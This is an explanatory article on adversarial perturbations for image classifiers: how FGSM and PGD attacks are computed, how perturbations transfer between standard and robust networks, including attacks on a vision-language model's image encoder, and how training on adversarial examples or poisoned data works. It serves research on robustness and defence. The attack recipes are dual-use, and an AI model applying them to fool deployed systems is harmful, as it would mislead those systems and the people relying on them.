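# Adversarial perturbations: why they often fail on other networks, and whether training only on adversarial examples works on clean images

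## Adversarial perturbations, transfer and three ways to train on them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed from a trained neural network to make that network misclassify the image. The change is usually too slight for a person to notice. A perturbed photograph of a hen, for example, still looks like a hen, but the network classifies it as an ostrich.

Two practical questions about adversarial perturbations are whether a perturbation computed from one network also fools a separately trained one, and how well a network trained only on perturbed images classifies ordinary ones. The second question has no single answer, because people use "training only on perturbed images" to describe several quite different experiments.

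### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, x, and outputs one of k classes. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, each x has 3,072 entries (32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network's parameters, θ, are numbers adjusted during training, and there are often millions of them. The network uses x and θ to compute a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and outputs the most probable class.

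The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on image x when the right answer is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Training lowers the loss by changing θ. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which measures how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases. The training program then moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction and repeats this over many batches of images. The loss also depends on the image x, and backpropagation can compute the gradient with respect to x just as efficiently. This gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value. An attacker keeps θ fixed and uses ∇ₓL to change the image in a direction that raises the loss.

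### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the phenomenon in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image x and a wrong class t, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network classify x + r as t while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for class t. This method found an adversarial example for every image they tried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

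In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar gradient method in 2013, and traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters back to 2004.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that a weighted sum is enough to explain why a tiny change to an image can do more than a large one. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that adversarial images sit in improbable pockets scattered densely among normal images. Suppose a classifier's score is w · x, with n weights of average size m. Moving every pixel value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. With 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range), the rise is about 96m. If the weights all have the same size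 and the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by less than 2m. The size of the shift therefore depends heavily on the direction of the change, and high-dimensional inputs have many small contributions that can add up.

### The one-step attack and the iterated attack

Deep networks are not weighted sums, but over short distances many of them behave roughly like one. For a small change δ,

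L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the last term is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This perturbation takes one gradient computation to find. For a linear classifier of two classes, it is exactly the worst possible change. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test on MNIST, the error of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They also showed an image on which ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs.

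On deep networks, though, a single step still leaves many images correctly classified. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied FGSM to a network trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The error rate was 63% to 69% across budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Increasing the budget sixteenfold barely changed the error rate, presumably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss further away.

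The remedy is to take many small steps and compute the gradient afresh after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest image inside the budget. For a per-pixel budget, this means clipping any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε back to the limit. An implementation also clips pixel values to the valid brightness range. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget rather than from x itself. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 and a total budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale, and tested with 20 steps.

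The loss is not a simple function of the image, so PGD might get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it 100,000 times on single images. The runs ended at nearly the same loss, but their perturbations were roughly at right angles to one another. One image therefore has many adversarial perturbations that are about equally damaging to the network they were computed on. The result doesn't show that they are equally damaging to another network.

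### Budgets

The budget ε limits how large the change may be, and it means little without a statement of how one measures size. The ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the change:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the best single step is the gradient rescaled to length ε, rather than its sign, so pixels with larger gradient entries change more. If the perturbation grows longer than ε, the projection in PGD shortens it without changing its direction.

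ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are not comparable. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.0314 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. But an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 also lets an attacker change three pixel values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched.

Papers also differ in their units. "ε = 8" in one paper and "ε = 8/255" or "0.031" in another are the same budget, and some authors report ε after rescaling the data, which makes it harder to interpret. A sensible experiment must also limit ε. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

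### Goals, accuracy and transfer

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer. It raises the loss for the true class, as in the formulas above. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong class, the target class t, and so it lowers the loss for t. In one step:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)).

The sign in front of ε has changed, and so has the label inside the loss. Kurakin and colleagues set t to the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, and with repeated steps they got a wrong answer on more than 99% of images. A wrong answer is not always t, so a success rate should state whether it counts every wrong answer or only t. Kurakin and colleagues call any image an attack produces a "candidate adversarial image", because some of these images do not fool the network. The success rate therefore also depends on whether the denominator includes the failed candidates.

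Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test images after an attack within a stated budget. A standard network, meaning one trained on clean images in the ordinary way, typically has high clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists such a network for CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

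Robust accuracy, unlike clean accuracy, depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it, so a published figure is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps, all with the same limit on perturbation size.

All these attacks need the parameters θ of the network they work on to compute the gradient. But anyone can then show the perturbed image to a different network. The source network is the one that supplied the gradient, and the receiving network is the one that gets the image afterwards. (Many papers call the latter the "target model", which is easily confused with the target class.) A perturbation transfers if it also works on the receiving network. The transfer rate is the share of perturbed images that succeed there, for a given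 goal and budget. Szegedy and colleagues already saw that some of their images fooled other networks and many did not.

### Three experiments with one description

"Training only on adversarial examples" can refer to at least three methods, and how well the resulting network does on clean images depends on the method.

The simplest uses a fixed adversarial set with true labels. Somebody trains a source network on clean images, freezes its parameters at θ₀, and computes one perturbation for every training image:

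maximise L(θ₀, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A new, randomly initialized network then trains on the pairs (x + δ, y). Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, using 250 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. They wanted to protect data. For example, a social media company might want to publish its users' photographs in a form that looks normal but is useless to anyone who scrapes them to train a classifier. The perturbations would have to work without the company knowing which network architecture the scraper planned to use.

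Fowl and colleagues also made a targeted version. A fixed rule g maps each class to a different one, such as hen to ostrich, and the perturbation δ minimises L(θ₀, x + δ, g(y)). The training set keeps the original label y, so a hen perturbed towards ostrich is still labelled as a hen.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, changed the label as well. They picked a target class t for each image, computed

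minimise L(θ₀, x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and stored the pair (x + δ, t). Now the perturbed hen goes into the training set as an ostrich, and to a person the entire set looks mislabelled. In one variant they drew t at random for each image. In another, t followed from the true class by a fixed rule, so that every hen became an ostrich. With the same rule, budget and source network, these could be the very same images as in Fowl and colleagues' targeted version, pixel for pixel. The two experiments would then differ only in the column of labels.

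Adversarial training, finally, has no fixed set. At each step the training program takes a batch of clean images, attacks the network in its current state, and updates the parameters on the perturbed batch with the true labels. When the same picture comes round again the network has changed, and the picture gets a new perturbation. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average, over all (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ].

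PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Adversarial training and training on the fixed set with true labels both pair perturbed images with correct labels. Fowl and colleagues explain that a network trained on a fixed set only has to fit one point near each original image, whereas adversarial training pushes the network toward the right answer everywhere within the budget around that image.

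| Design | Network under attack | When the perturbation is made | Label in training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, true labels | Frozen source network | Once, beforehand | True class | Fowl and colleagues |
| Fixed set, target labels | Frozen source network | Once, beforehand | Target class | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | The network in training | Afresh at every step | True class | Mądry and colleagues |

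Adversarial training can include clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on perturbed ones, while Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 16 of the 32 images in each batch. Both procedures fit NIST's definition of adversarial training, which is adding adversarial examples with their correct labels during training. Mądry and colleagues instead replaced every clean training image with a perturbed one. Clean accuracy after training on a mixture is not evidence of how well a network trained only on adversarial examples would classify clean images.

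### A toy problem

Real image data are too complicated for anyone to predict what each of these designs should produce. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) devised an artificial problem simple enough to work out by hand. The version below has the same structure but different numbers.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each example has one strong feature, s, and a hundred weak ones, x₁ to x₁₀₀. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with y 90% of the time (95% in the original). Classifiers may use only its sign. Given y, each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.4 (an ℓ∞ constraint), twice the magnitude of the weak features' mean.

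The sign of a single weak feature matches y only about 58% of the time, but a classifier can add the 100 weak features together. Their sum S = x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ has mean 20y and standard deviation 10, because the mean grows in proportion to the number of features, while the standard deviation of independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. The sign of S is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the direction opposite to y, so the weak features together give 97.7% accuracy, compared with 90% for the strong feature.

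The best classifier uses everything and weighs each piece of evidence by its log-odds. A weak feature with value xᵢ contributes 0.4xᵢ in favour of y = +1, and the strong feature contributes ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 in favour of its own sign. Divide through by 0.4, and the rule is to answer with the sign of

S + 5.5 · sign(s).

When the strong feature is right, which happens 90% of the time, the margin is 25.5, or 2.55 standard deviations of the noise, and the rule is correct in 99.5% of cases. When the strong feature is wrong, the margin shrinks to 14.5 and the rule is correct in 92.7% of cases. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 92.7% ≈ 98.8%. The strong feature therefore adds only about one percentage point to the accuracy of the weak ones alone, so a learner trained only for clean accuracy will rely mainly on the weak ones.

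The rule is linear in the weak features, so the attacker's one-step attack is optimal. It shifts each weak feature by −0.4y, which moves their means from 0.2y to −0.2y and makes them look exactly like weak features from the opposite class. S then has mean −20y, and its sign is right only 2.3% of the time. The weak features are a toy version of non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a change within the budget can reverse.

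The same budget cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, because it can only lower s from 1 to 0.6. A classifier that used s alone would therefore have 90% accuracy on both clean and attacked data. The classifier that is most accurate on clean data falls from 98.8% to about 6.7% under attack, because the strong feature's contribution of 5.5 is far too small to offset the reversal of S.

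## How to measure transfer, and when it happens

In the toy problem, the shift that fools the best classifier also fools any classifier that adds up the weak features, but it has no effect on one that uses only the strong feature. Transfer depends on what the two classifiers have in common. Nobody can determine this from the parameters of two real networks, so researchers measure transfer by experiment. Published transfer rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because researchers measure them differently.

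### A procedure

To measure how well perturbations transfer from a source network to a receiving network:

1. Keep only the test images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly.
2. Fix the budget and the goal (for a targeted attack, also the rule for choosing the target class t).
3. Attack the source network, and check that the attack works there.
4. Show the perturbed images to the receiving network and count the successes.
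5. Add random noise of the same size to the same images and count the receiving network's errors.
6. Attack the receiving network directly, with the same goal and budget, and divide the rate from step 4 by the success rate of this direct attack.

Researchers call the attack in step 6 a white-box attack, because the attacker sees inside the network that the images are supposed to fool. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, call the result of the division the normalised transfer rate:

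normalised transfer rate = transfer rate / white-box success rate on the receiving network.

A made-up example shows how much the steps matter. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. A standard source network classifies 940 of them correctly, a robust receiving network classifies 800 correctly, and 780 images are in both groups. An untargeted attack on the source at 8/255 fools the source on 775 of those 780 images and the receiving network on 78, so the transfer rate is 78/780 = 10%. Someone who skipped the first step would also count the 200 images that the receiving network got wrong before the attack and report about 28%.

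If random noise of the same size makes the receiving network err on 16 of the 780 images, then about 62 of the 78 errors depend on the perturbation's direction and not just its size. If a white-box attack on the receiving network succeeds on 312 images (40%), the normalised transfer rate is 78/312 = 25%, or 62/296 ≈ 21% after subtracting the noise errors from both counts.

An attacker who has only the source network will fool the receiving network on 10% of images. The 25% is that rate divided by the success rate of a white-box attack, which has full access to the receiving network, so it better measures how much the two networks share. The two figures can be far apart when the receiving network is robust, but they are nearly equal for a standard network because a white-box attack fools it almost every time.

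The normalised rate can exceed 100% because the white-box attack may miss some images on which the network is vulnerable. A rate above 100% is a sign that the white-box attack was too weak. The filter in step 1 keeps only images that every network classifies correctly, so comparing more networks leaves fewer images, probably the easier ones. A study of eight networks may therefore report lower transfer rates than a study of only two of them would.

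### Large budgets and easy goals

Wang and colleagues compared eight classifiers, a standard and a robust version of each of four architectures, on 500 photographs labeled with ImageNet's classes. Two of the architectures, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The other two, ViT-B and Swin-B, are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

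Many papers on transfer use untargeted attacks at 16/255. Wang and colleagues warn that such a large change may damage the picture enough to cause errors on many networks, even if those networks share no weakness. They therefore prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255 and use targeted attacks as a further check, since distortion alone will rarely produce the one class in a thousand that the attacker chose.

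They attacked the standard ResNet-50 with plain PGD and with six methods that other researchers had designed to transfer well. The strongest of the six, OPS, transforms the input while it computes the perturbation. These are the average transfer rates to the other three standard networks:

| Attack on standard ResNet-50 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
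|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Five other transfer attacks | 17.1–51.4% | 5.5–8.6% | 0.0–1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

The same attack can therefore look powerful or useless depending on which column you read. Most of these attacks still fooled their own source at the smaller budget, so the low numbers usually reflect poor transfer. Step 3 is useful because there are exceptions. AWT, for example, had a targeted transfer rate of 0.0% at 4/255, but its success rate on the source was also 0.0%.

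The evidence that distortion inflates the first column is weaker than the warning suggests. Wang and colleagues cite the effect of changing the source network. Untargeted PGD at 16/255 fools the four standard networks on 78.5% of images when the source is the robust Swin-B, compared with 6.2% when it is the standard ResNet-50. Both attacks had the same budget, so size alone can't explain the difference. Perturbations from a robust network may spoil the visible object more, or they may exploit something that all the networks use. The paper's tables don't include random noise, which would only partly settle the matter because it lacks the structure of an attack. A better control might be to add each perturbation to a different photograph from the one it was made for.

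### Transfer between standard networks

Szegedy and colleagues already included a noise control in 2013. They trained several small networks on MNIST and, for each network, computed perturbations just large enough to fool it on every image. Perturbations from a network with two hidden layers of 100 units fooled a similar network with layers of 200 units on 6.6% of images. The rate in the other direction was 20.3%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than either set of perturbations, caused no errors on these two networks.

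The training data made a difference too. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Perturbing test images to fool one network gave the other an error rate of 5.9% in one direction and 8.2% in the reverse. Noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%. The networks misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of unperturbed test images, so more than a third of the 5.9% would have been errors anyway. A third network, with a different design but trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 26.2% of the images perturbed to fool the first.

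They then increased the size of the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction. The 5.9% rate rose to 43% and the 26.2% rate to 98%, while random noise of size 0.1 still gave under 3%. A minimal perturbation only just crosses the source network's decision boundary, so it may point in the right direction for the other network but be too small to fool it. A low transfer rate for minimal perturbations is therefore poor evidence about how well perturbations that use the whole of a fixed budget transfer.

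**Random seed.** Mądry and colleagues found that changing only the random seed gave standard networks almost no protection against transferred perturbations. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and training method but different random initial weights, because they expected transfer to be strongest between such pairs. On CIFAR-10, with 7 steps of untargeted PGD and a budget of 8/255, perturbations from one standard network reduced the other's accuracy from 95.2% to 0.0%. For a narrower pair of standard networks, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 6.6%.

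*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) measured the angle between two networks' adversarial perturbations during training on a two-class task, cats against dogs from CIFAR-10. Before training, when both networks were randomly initialized, the average angle was nearly 90°, as the angle between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions nearly always is. After a single training step, it was less than 40°, even though the networks had trained on different images and their accuracy was still 50%, no better than chance.

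BenShmuel traces the effect to the first layer, where the weights of different neurons receive similar updates, even in separate networks. If the update is large compared with the initial weights, both networks end up sensitive to similar directions. Adam, a training algorithm, makes this more likely because it divides each gradient entry by its own magnitude, so its first step is large even when the gradient is tiny. Plain gradient descent produced a smaller effect. However, BenShmuel counted an angle of 110° as 70°, so some of the apparent alignment could come from perturbations that point in opposing directions and would not transfer. Still, reports of transfer should state the optimiser and learning rate, since two networks may resemble each other partly because of how their training began.

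**Architecture.** On ImageNet, architecture can matter a great deal. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used four small source networks and eight larger receiving networks, each in a standard and a robust version. The untargeted perturbations, at 16/255, were made with MIG, which averages gradients over 20 copies of the image at different brightness levels and carries momentum from step to step.

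They report the receiving network's accuracy and did not discard images it already got wrong. One can correct for this roughly by computing

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy,

which assumes that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified. By this measure, perturbations from a standard DenseNet121 fooled its larger relative DenseNet201 on 89% of images and the transformer ViT-B/16 on 37%. From EfficientNet-B0, the rate was 93% for MobileNetV3, which borrows parts of EfficientNet's design according to Awad and colleagues, and 48% for ViT-B/16.

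Reaching a chosen class on another network is much harder than causing any error, but success rates can be higher than those in the table above. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made targeted perturbations at 16/255 from a standard ResNet-50, using 300 steps and several techniques meant to improve transfer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, 9.6% of the images reached the target class on VGG16, an older convolutional network. Raising the target class's score directly, before its conversion into a probability, increased the rate to 40.0%. The same method reached 77.9% on DenseNet121 but only 3.9% on a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks on classifiers for 10 steps and tested them on newer architectures, which probably explains some of their near-zero targeted rates.

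Adversarial perturbations therefore often fail on other networks when plain PGD is used between different ImageNet architectures, and in nearly all targeted attacks with small budgets. This is not the case between two CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their random seed, or between closely related ImageNet architectures when the attack is strong and the budget is large.

### Slightly robust sources

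An attacker can also improve transfer by choosing a different source. Springer and colleagues took ten versions of ResNet-50, one standard and nine with adversarial training against ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They made targeted perturbations from each, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and showed them to standard networks. These are the shares of 1,000 images that reached the target class:

| Budget in the source's training (ℓ2) | VGG16 | ResNet50V2 | ViT | CLIP |
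|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 40.0% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 64.5% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The CLIP column is perhaps the most surprising, because CLIP learned to match images with captions and never trained on ImageNet's labels. The source network in the middle row was only very slightly robust. It had learned to resist changes with an ℓ2 length of 0.1, while a perturbation at 16/255 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels can have an ℓ2 length of about 24. Springer and colleagues did not remove images that the receiving networks already misclassified, but this hardly matters in a targeted test, because a network seldom assigns an unperturbed image to a randomly chosen class out of 1,000.

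Their explanation is that slightly robust networks rely on patterns that many other networks also use. A standard network can recognise a dog by any of many small cues, such as the texture of its nose, and two standard networks may rely on different ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), published earlier the same year, argues that such cues are often parts of larger patterns, such as the shape of the whole dog. A network that must withstand small changes has to rely more on the larger patterns, of which there are fewer.

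Researchers tested the idea by building CIFAR-10 images that carry only the features one particular network uses. For each test image, they altered an unrelated picture until the network's second-to-last layer responded as it did to the test image, then gave the altered picture the test image's label. A separately trained standard network classified 58.3% of these pictures correctly when they came from another standard network, 79.9% when they came from a slightly robust one, and 56.3% when they came from a more strongly robust one. Part of the gap between 58.3% and 79.9% may instead arise because pictures built from a standard network need little alteration and stay close to the unrelated starting image.

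Springer and colleagues ran a more direct test in the ImageNet paper. They perturbed images so that the source's second-to-last layer responded as it would to a different photograph, then checked whether a receiving network's layer did the same. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for responses that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For VGG16, the average similarity was 0.33 with a standard source, 0.53 with the source trained at 0.1, and 0.33 with the source trained at 5. For the vision transformer, the corresponding averages were 0.07, about 0.21, and 0.09.

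The fall at the end fits the same account. A strongly robust network probably doesn't use many of the fragile patterns that standard networks depend on, so an attack on it doesn't change them. Springer and colleagues present this part as a hypothesis, but they did establish that the best source for attacking standard networks lies somewhere between a standard network and a very robust one. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with plain PGD, a slightly robust source helped targeted attacks a lot but untargeted ones only a little.

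### Transfer between robust networks

The pattern changes when the receiving network is robust. In Springer and colleagues' tests, targeted perturbations from a standard source almost never succeeded on strongly robust networks, but success rose substantially as the source became more robust. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast with untargeted PGD at 4/255. Perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images, despite the shared architecture, while perturbations from the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6%.

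Between different robust networks, the transfer rate averaged 5.8% over twelve pairs, but the white-box attack itself succeeded on only 14.2% to 42.0% of images, depending on the network. With the robust ViT-B as the source and the robust ResNet-50 as the receiving network, the transfer rate is 7.4%, or 37 of the 500 images. The white-box attack succeeds on 161, so the normalised rate is 37/161 ≈ 23%. The average normalised rate over all twelve pairs is about 18%. For the standard networks, which a white-box attack fools nearly every time, the normalised rate stays near 3%.

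The 161 vulnerable images may be borderline cases, but not just any disturbance causes an error on them. Perturbations from the standard source had the same budget as those from the three robust sources, yet they fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 2 images, compared with 34 to 37 for the robust sources.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to shared sensitivity. They reduced each network's gradient to a three-valued map of whether raising a pixel's value would noticeably increase the loss, noticeably decrease it, or do neither. The maps of two robust networks were consistently similar, but any pair that included a standard network had near-zero similarity. They also note that OPS transferred no better than PGD between robust networks, at 5.9%, though OPS was also much worse than PGD at fooling the robust networks it was computed on.

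The paper's most prominent figure, an average transfer rate of 80.4% at 4/255, comes from tests of purifiers, programs that try to clean an image before a classifier sees it. The source and receiving systems in those tests used the same standard ResNet-50 as their classifier, so the figure is weak evidence of how well perturbations transfer between separately trained classifiers.

The contrast between standard and robust sources also appears in a model that answers questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues kept the language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, fixed and switched its image encoder between standard CLIP and three robust encoders, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. At 4/255, perturbations made on CLIP spoiled at most 0.6% of the answers given with a robust encoder. Perturbations transferred between robust encoders spoiled 6.0% to 11.8%, and the white-box rates were only 12.8% to 13.8%. Normalised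 by the white-box rates, transfer between robust encoders was 43% to 91%.

At 16/255, perturbations from CLIP still spoiled no more than 0.8% of answers, whereas those transferred between robust encoders spoiled 23.8% to 34.8%. One normalised rate is 105%, because perturbations from TeCoA did slightly more damage to SimCLIP than the white-box attack did. The high rates may be partly due to the robust encoders' common origin, since they are more closely related than the image classifiers. All three are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and FARE and SimCLIP, which transfer best to each other at 4/255, were both fine-tuned without labels.

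Awad and colleagues reached the same conclusion about robust sources on a larger scale. Averaged over 32 pairs, the receiving networks' accuracy under attack was:

| Source | Standard receiving networks (78.3% on clean images) | Robust receiving networks (64.3% on clean images) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

With the same correction for clean accuracy, the transfer rate is about 58% between standard networks and about 80% between robust ones. Awad and colleagues call this a paradox, because a defence that protects each network also makes it a better source of attacks on others. But their robust networks were only mildly robust, having been trained with a budget of 2/255, and the attack used eight times as much. Even at 5/255, white-box PGD reduced the average accuracy of the eight robust receiving networks to about 10%. They must have had very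 little resistance left at 16/255, so the 80% rate was measured with perturbations far larger than their training had prepared them for.

### Why the studies disagree

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that training against stronger attacks decreases transfer. On CIFAR-10, their robust network kept an accuracy of 64.2% against perturbations from an independently trained robust copy, while a standard network fell to 0.0% against perturbations from its own copy. The table puts the three studies on roughly the same scale, using the correction for clean accuracy for the first two and the wider of the two architectures for Mądry and colleagues.

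| | Mądry and colleagues | Awad and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet classes |
| Untargeted attack | PGD, 8/255 | MIG, 16/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
| Architectures | Same, new random weights | Different | Different, except in the mixed pairs |
| Standard to standard | 100% | 58% | 2.8% |
| Standard to robust | 1.5% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Robust to standard | 16% | 66% | 5.6% |
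| Robust to robust | 26% | 80% | 5.8% |
| Robust to robust, normalised | 62% | about 80% or slightly more | 18% |

In all three studies, a robust network is far more vulnerable to perturbations from another robust network than to perturbations from a standard one. Mądry and colleagues reported that adversarial training helped against transferred attacks from every kind of source except other networks trained the same way. The studies disagree about whether perturbations transfer more between two robust networks than between two standard ones.

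Normalising by the white-box loss explains part of the gap between standard and robust pairs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, white-box PGD with 7 steps reduced the robust network's accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%, a loss of 37.3 points. The transferred attack reduced it by 23.1 points, or 62% of the white-box loss. Normalisation therefore raises the figure for robust pairs from 26% to 62%, but standard pairs still transfer more, at 100%. Wang and colleagues' opposite result in 2026 doesn't depend on normalisation, since their robust pairs had twice the transfer rate of their standard pairs without it.

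Mądry and colleagues also concluded in 2017 that adversarial examples transfer less between larger networks, but for robust networks, differences in clean accuracy explain almost all of this effect. They based the conclusion on a wide robust network that kept 64.2% accuracy on adversarial examples from its twin, while a narrow one kept only 57.7%. The wide network was also more accurate on clean images, at 87.3% compared with 79.4%. The attacks therefore removed 26% of the wide network's correct answers and 27% of the narrow one's.

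Adversarial perturbations transfer more often between robust networks than between standard ones even at a budget of 4/255, and a larger budget widens the gap. When Wang and colleagues raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the transfer rate between robust networks rose from 5.8% to 37.2%, and the normalised rate rose from about 18% to about 43%. The rate for plain PGD between standard networks rose only from 2.8% to 6.2%.

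Most of the conflict seems to come from the standard pairs used as the baseline. Their transfer rate ranges from 2.8% in one study to 100% in another, while the normalised rates for robust pairs range only from 18% to 80%. Mądry and colleagues compared twins. Perturbations transfer almost perfectly between standard twins, so robust twins can't do better. The later studies mostly compared different architectures, and standard networks with different architectures have much less in common.

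Awad and colleagues' results for individual pairs support this reading. From DenseNet121 to the closely related DenseNet201, the corrected transfer rate is 89% for both the standard and the robust pair. From DenseNet121 to the very different ViT-B/16, it is 37% for the standard pair and 68% for the robust pair. In these two cases, robustness made a difference only when the architectures were very different. The pattern does not always hold, since ViT-Tiny and ViT-B/16 are both vision transformers, yet the rate from the first to the second is 60% for the standard pair and 90% for the robust pair.

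Relatedness probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the studies also differ in their images, number of classes and attacks. None of the three compares transfer between twin networks with transfer between unrelated architectures on the same data, at the same budget and with both white-box and noise controls. Without that experiment, it is hard to say how much of the difference between 100% and 2.8% is due to architecture and how much to going from ten classes of small pictures to a thousand classes of photographs.

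## Why a perturbation made for one network can fail on another

Two networks trained for the same task usually respond to some of the same patterns and some different ones. An attack follows the source network's gradient, so the perturbation contains both kinds, but only the shared patterns can cause errors in the other network.

### The shared part of a gradient and the rest

Suppose networks A and B have these gradients at the same image:

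g_A = s + u_A, g_B = s + u_B.

Here s is the part they share, and u_A and u_B are each network's own part, at right angles to s and to each other. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε moves the image a distance ε along g_A. To a first approximation, this raises B's loss by

ε · ‖s‖² / ‖g_A‖ = ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attack on B would raise its loss by ε · ‖g_B‖, so cos θ is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the same cosine and propose it as a way of comparing possible source networks.

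The hundred weak features of the toy problem, each with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1, give an example. Suppose A adds up weak features 1 to 60, B adds up 41 to 100, and neither uses the strong feature. Each sum has mean 12y and standard deviation √60 ≈ 7.7, so each network is right 93.9% of the time. The attack on A shifts features 1 to 60 by the full budget, −0.4y. It leaves the others alone, because A's gradient is zero there. The means of the two sums become

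A: 60 × (−0.2y) = −12y,
B: 20 × (−0.2y) + 40 × 0.2y = 4y.

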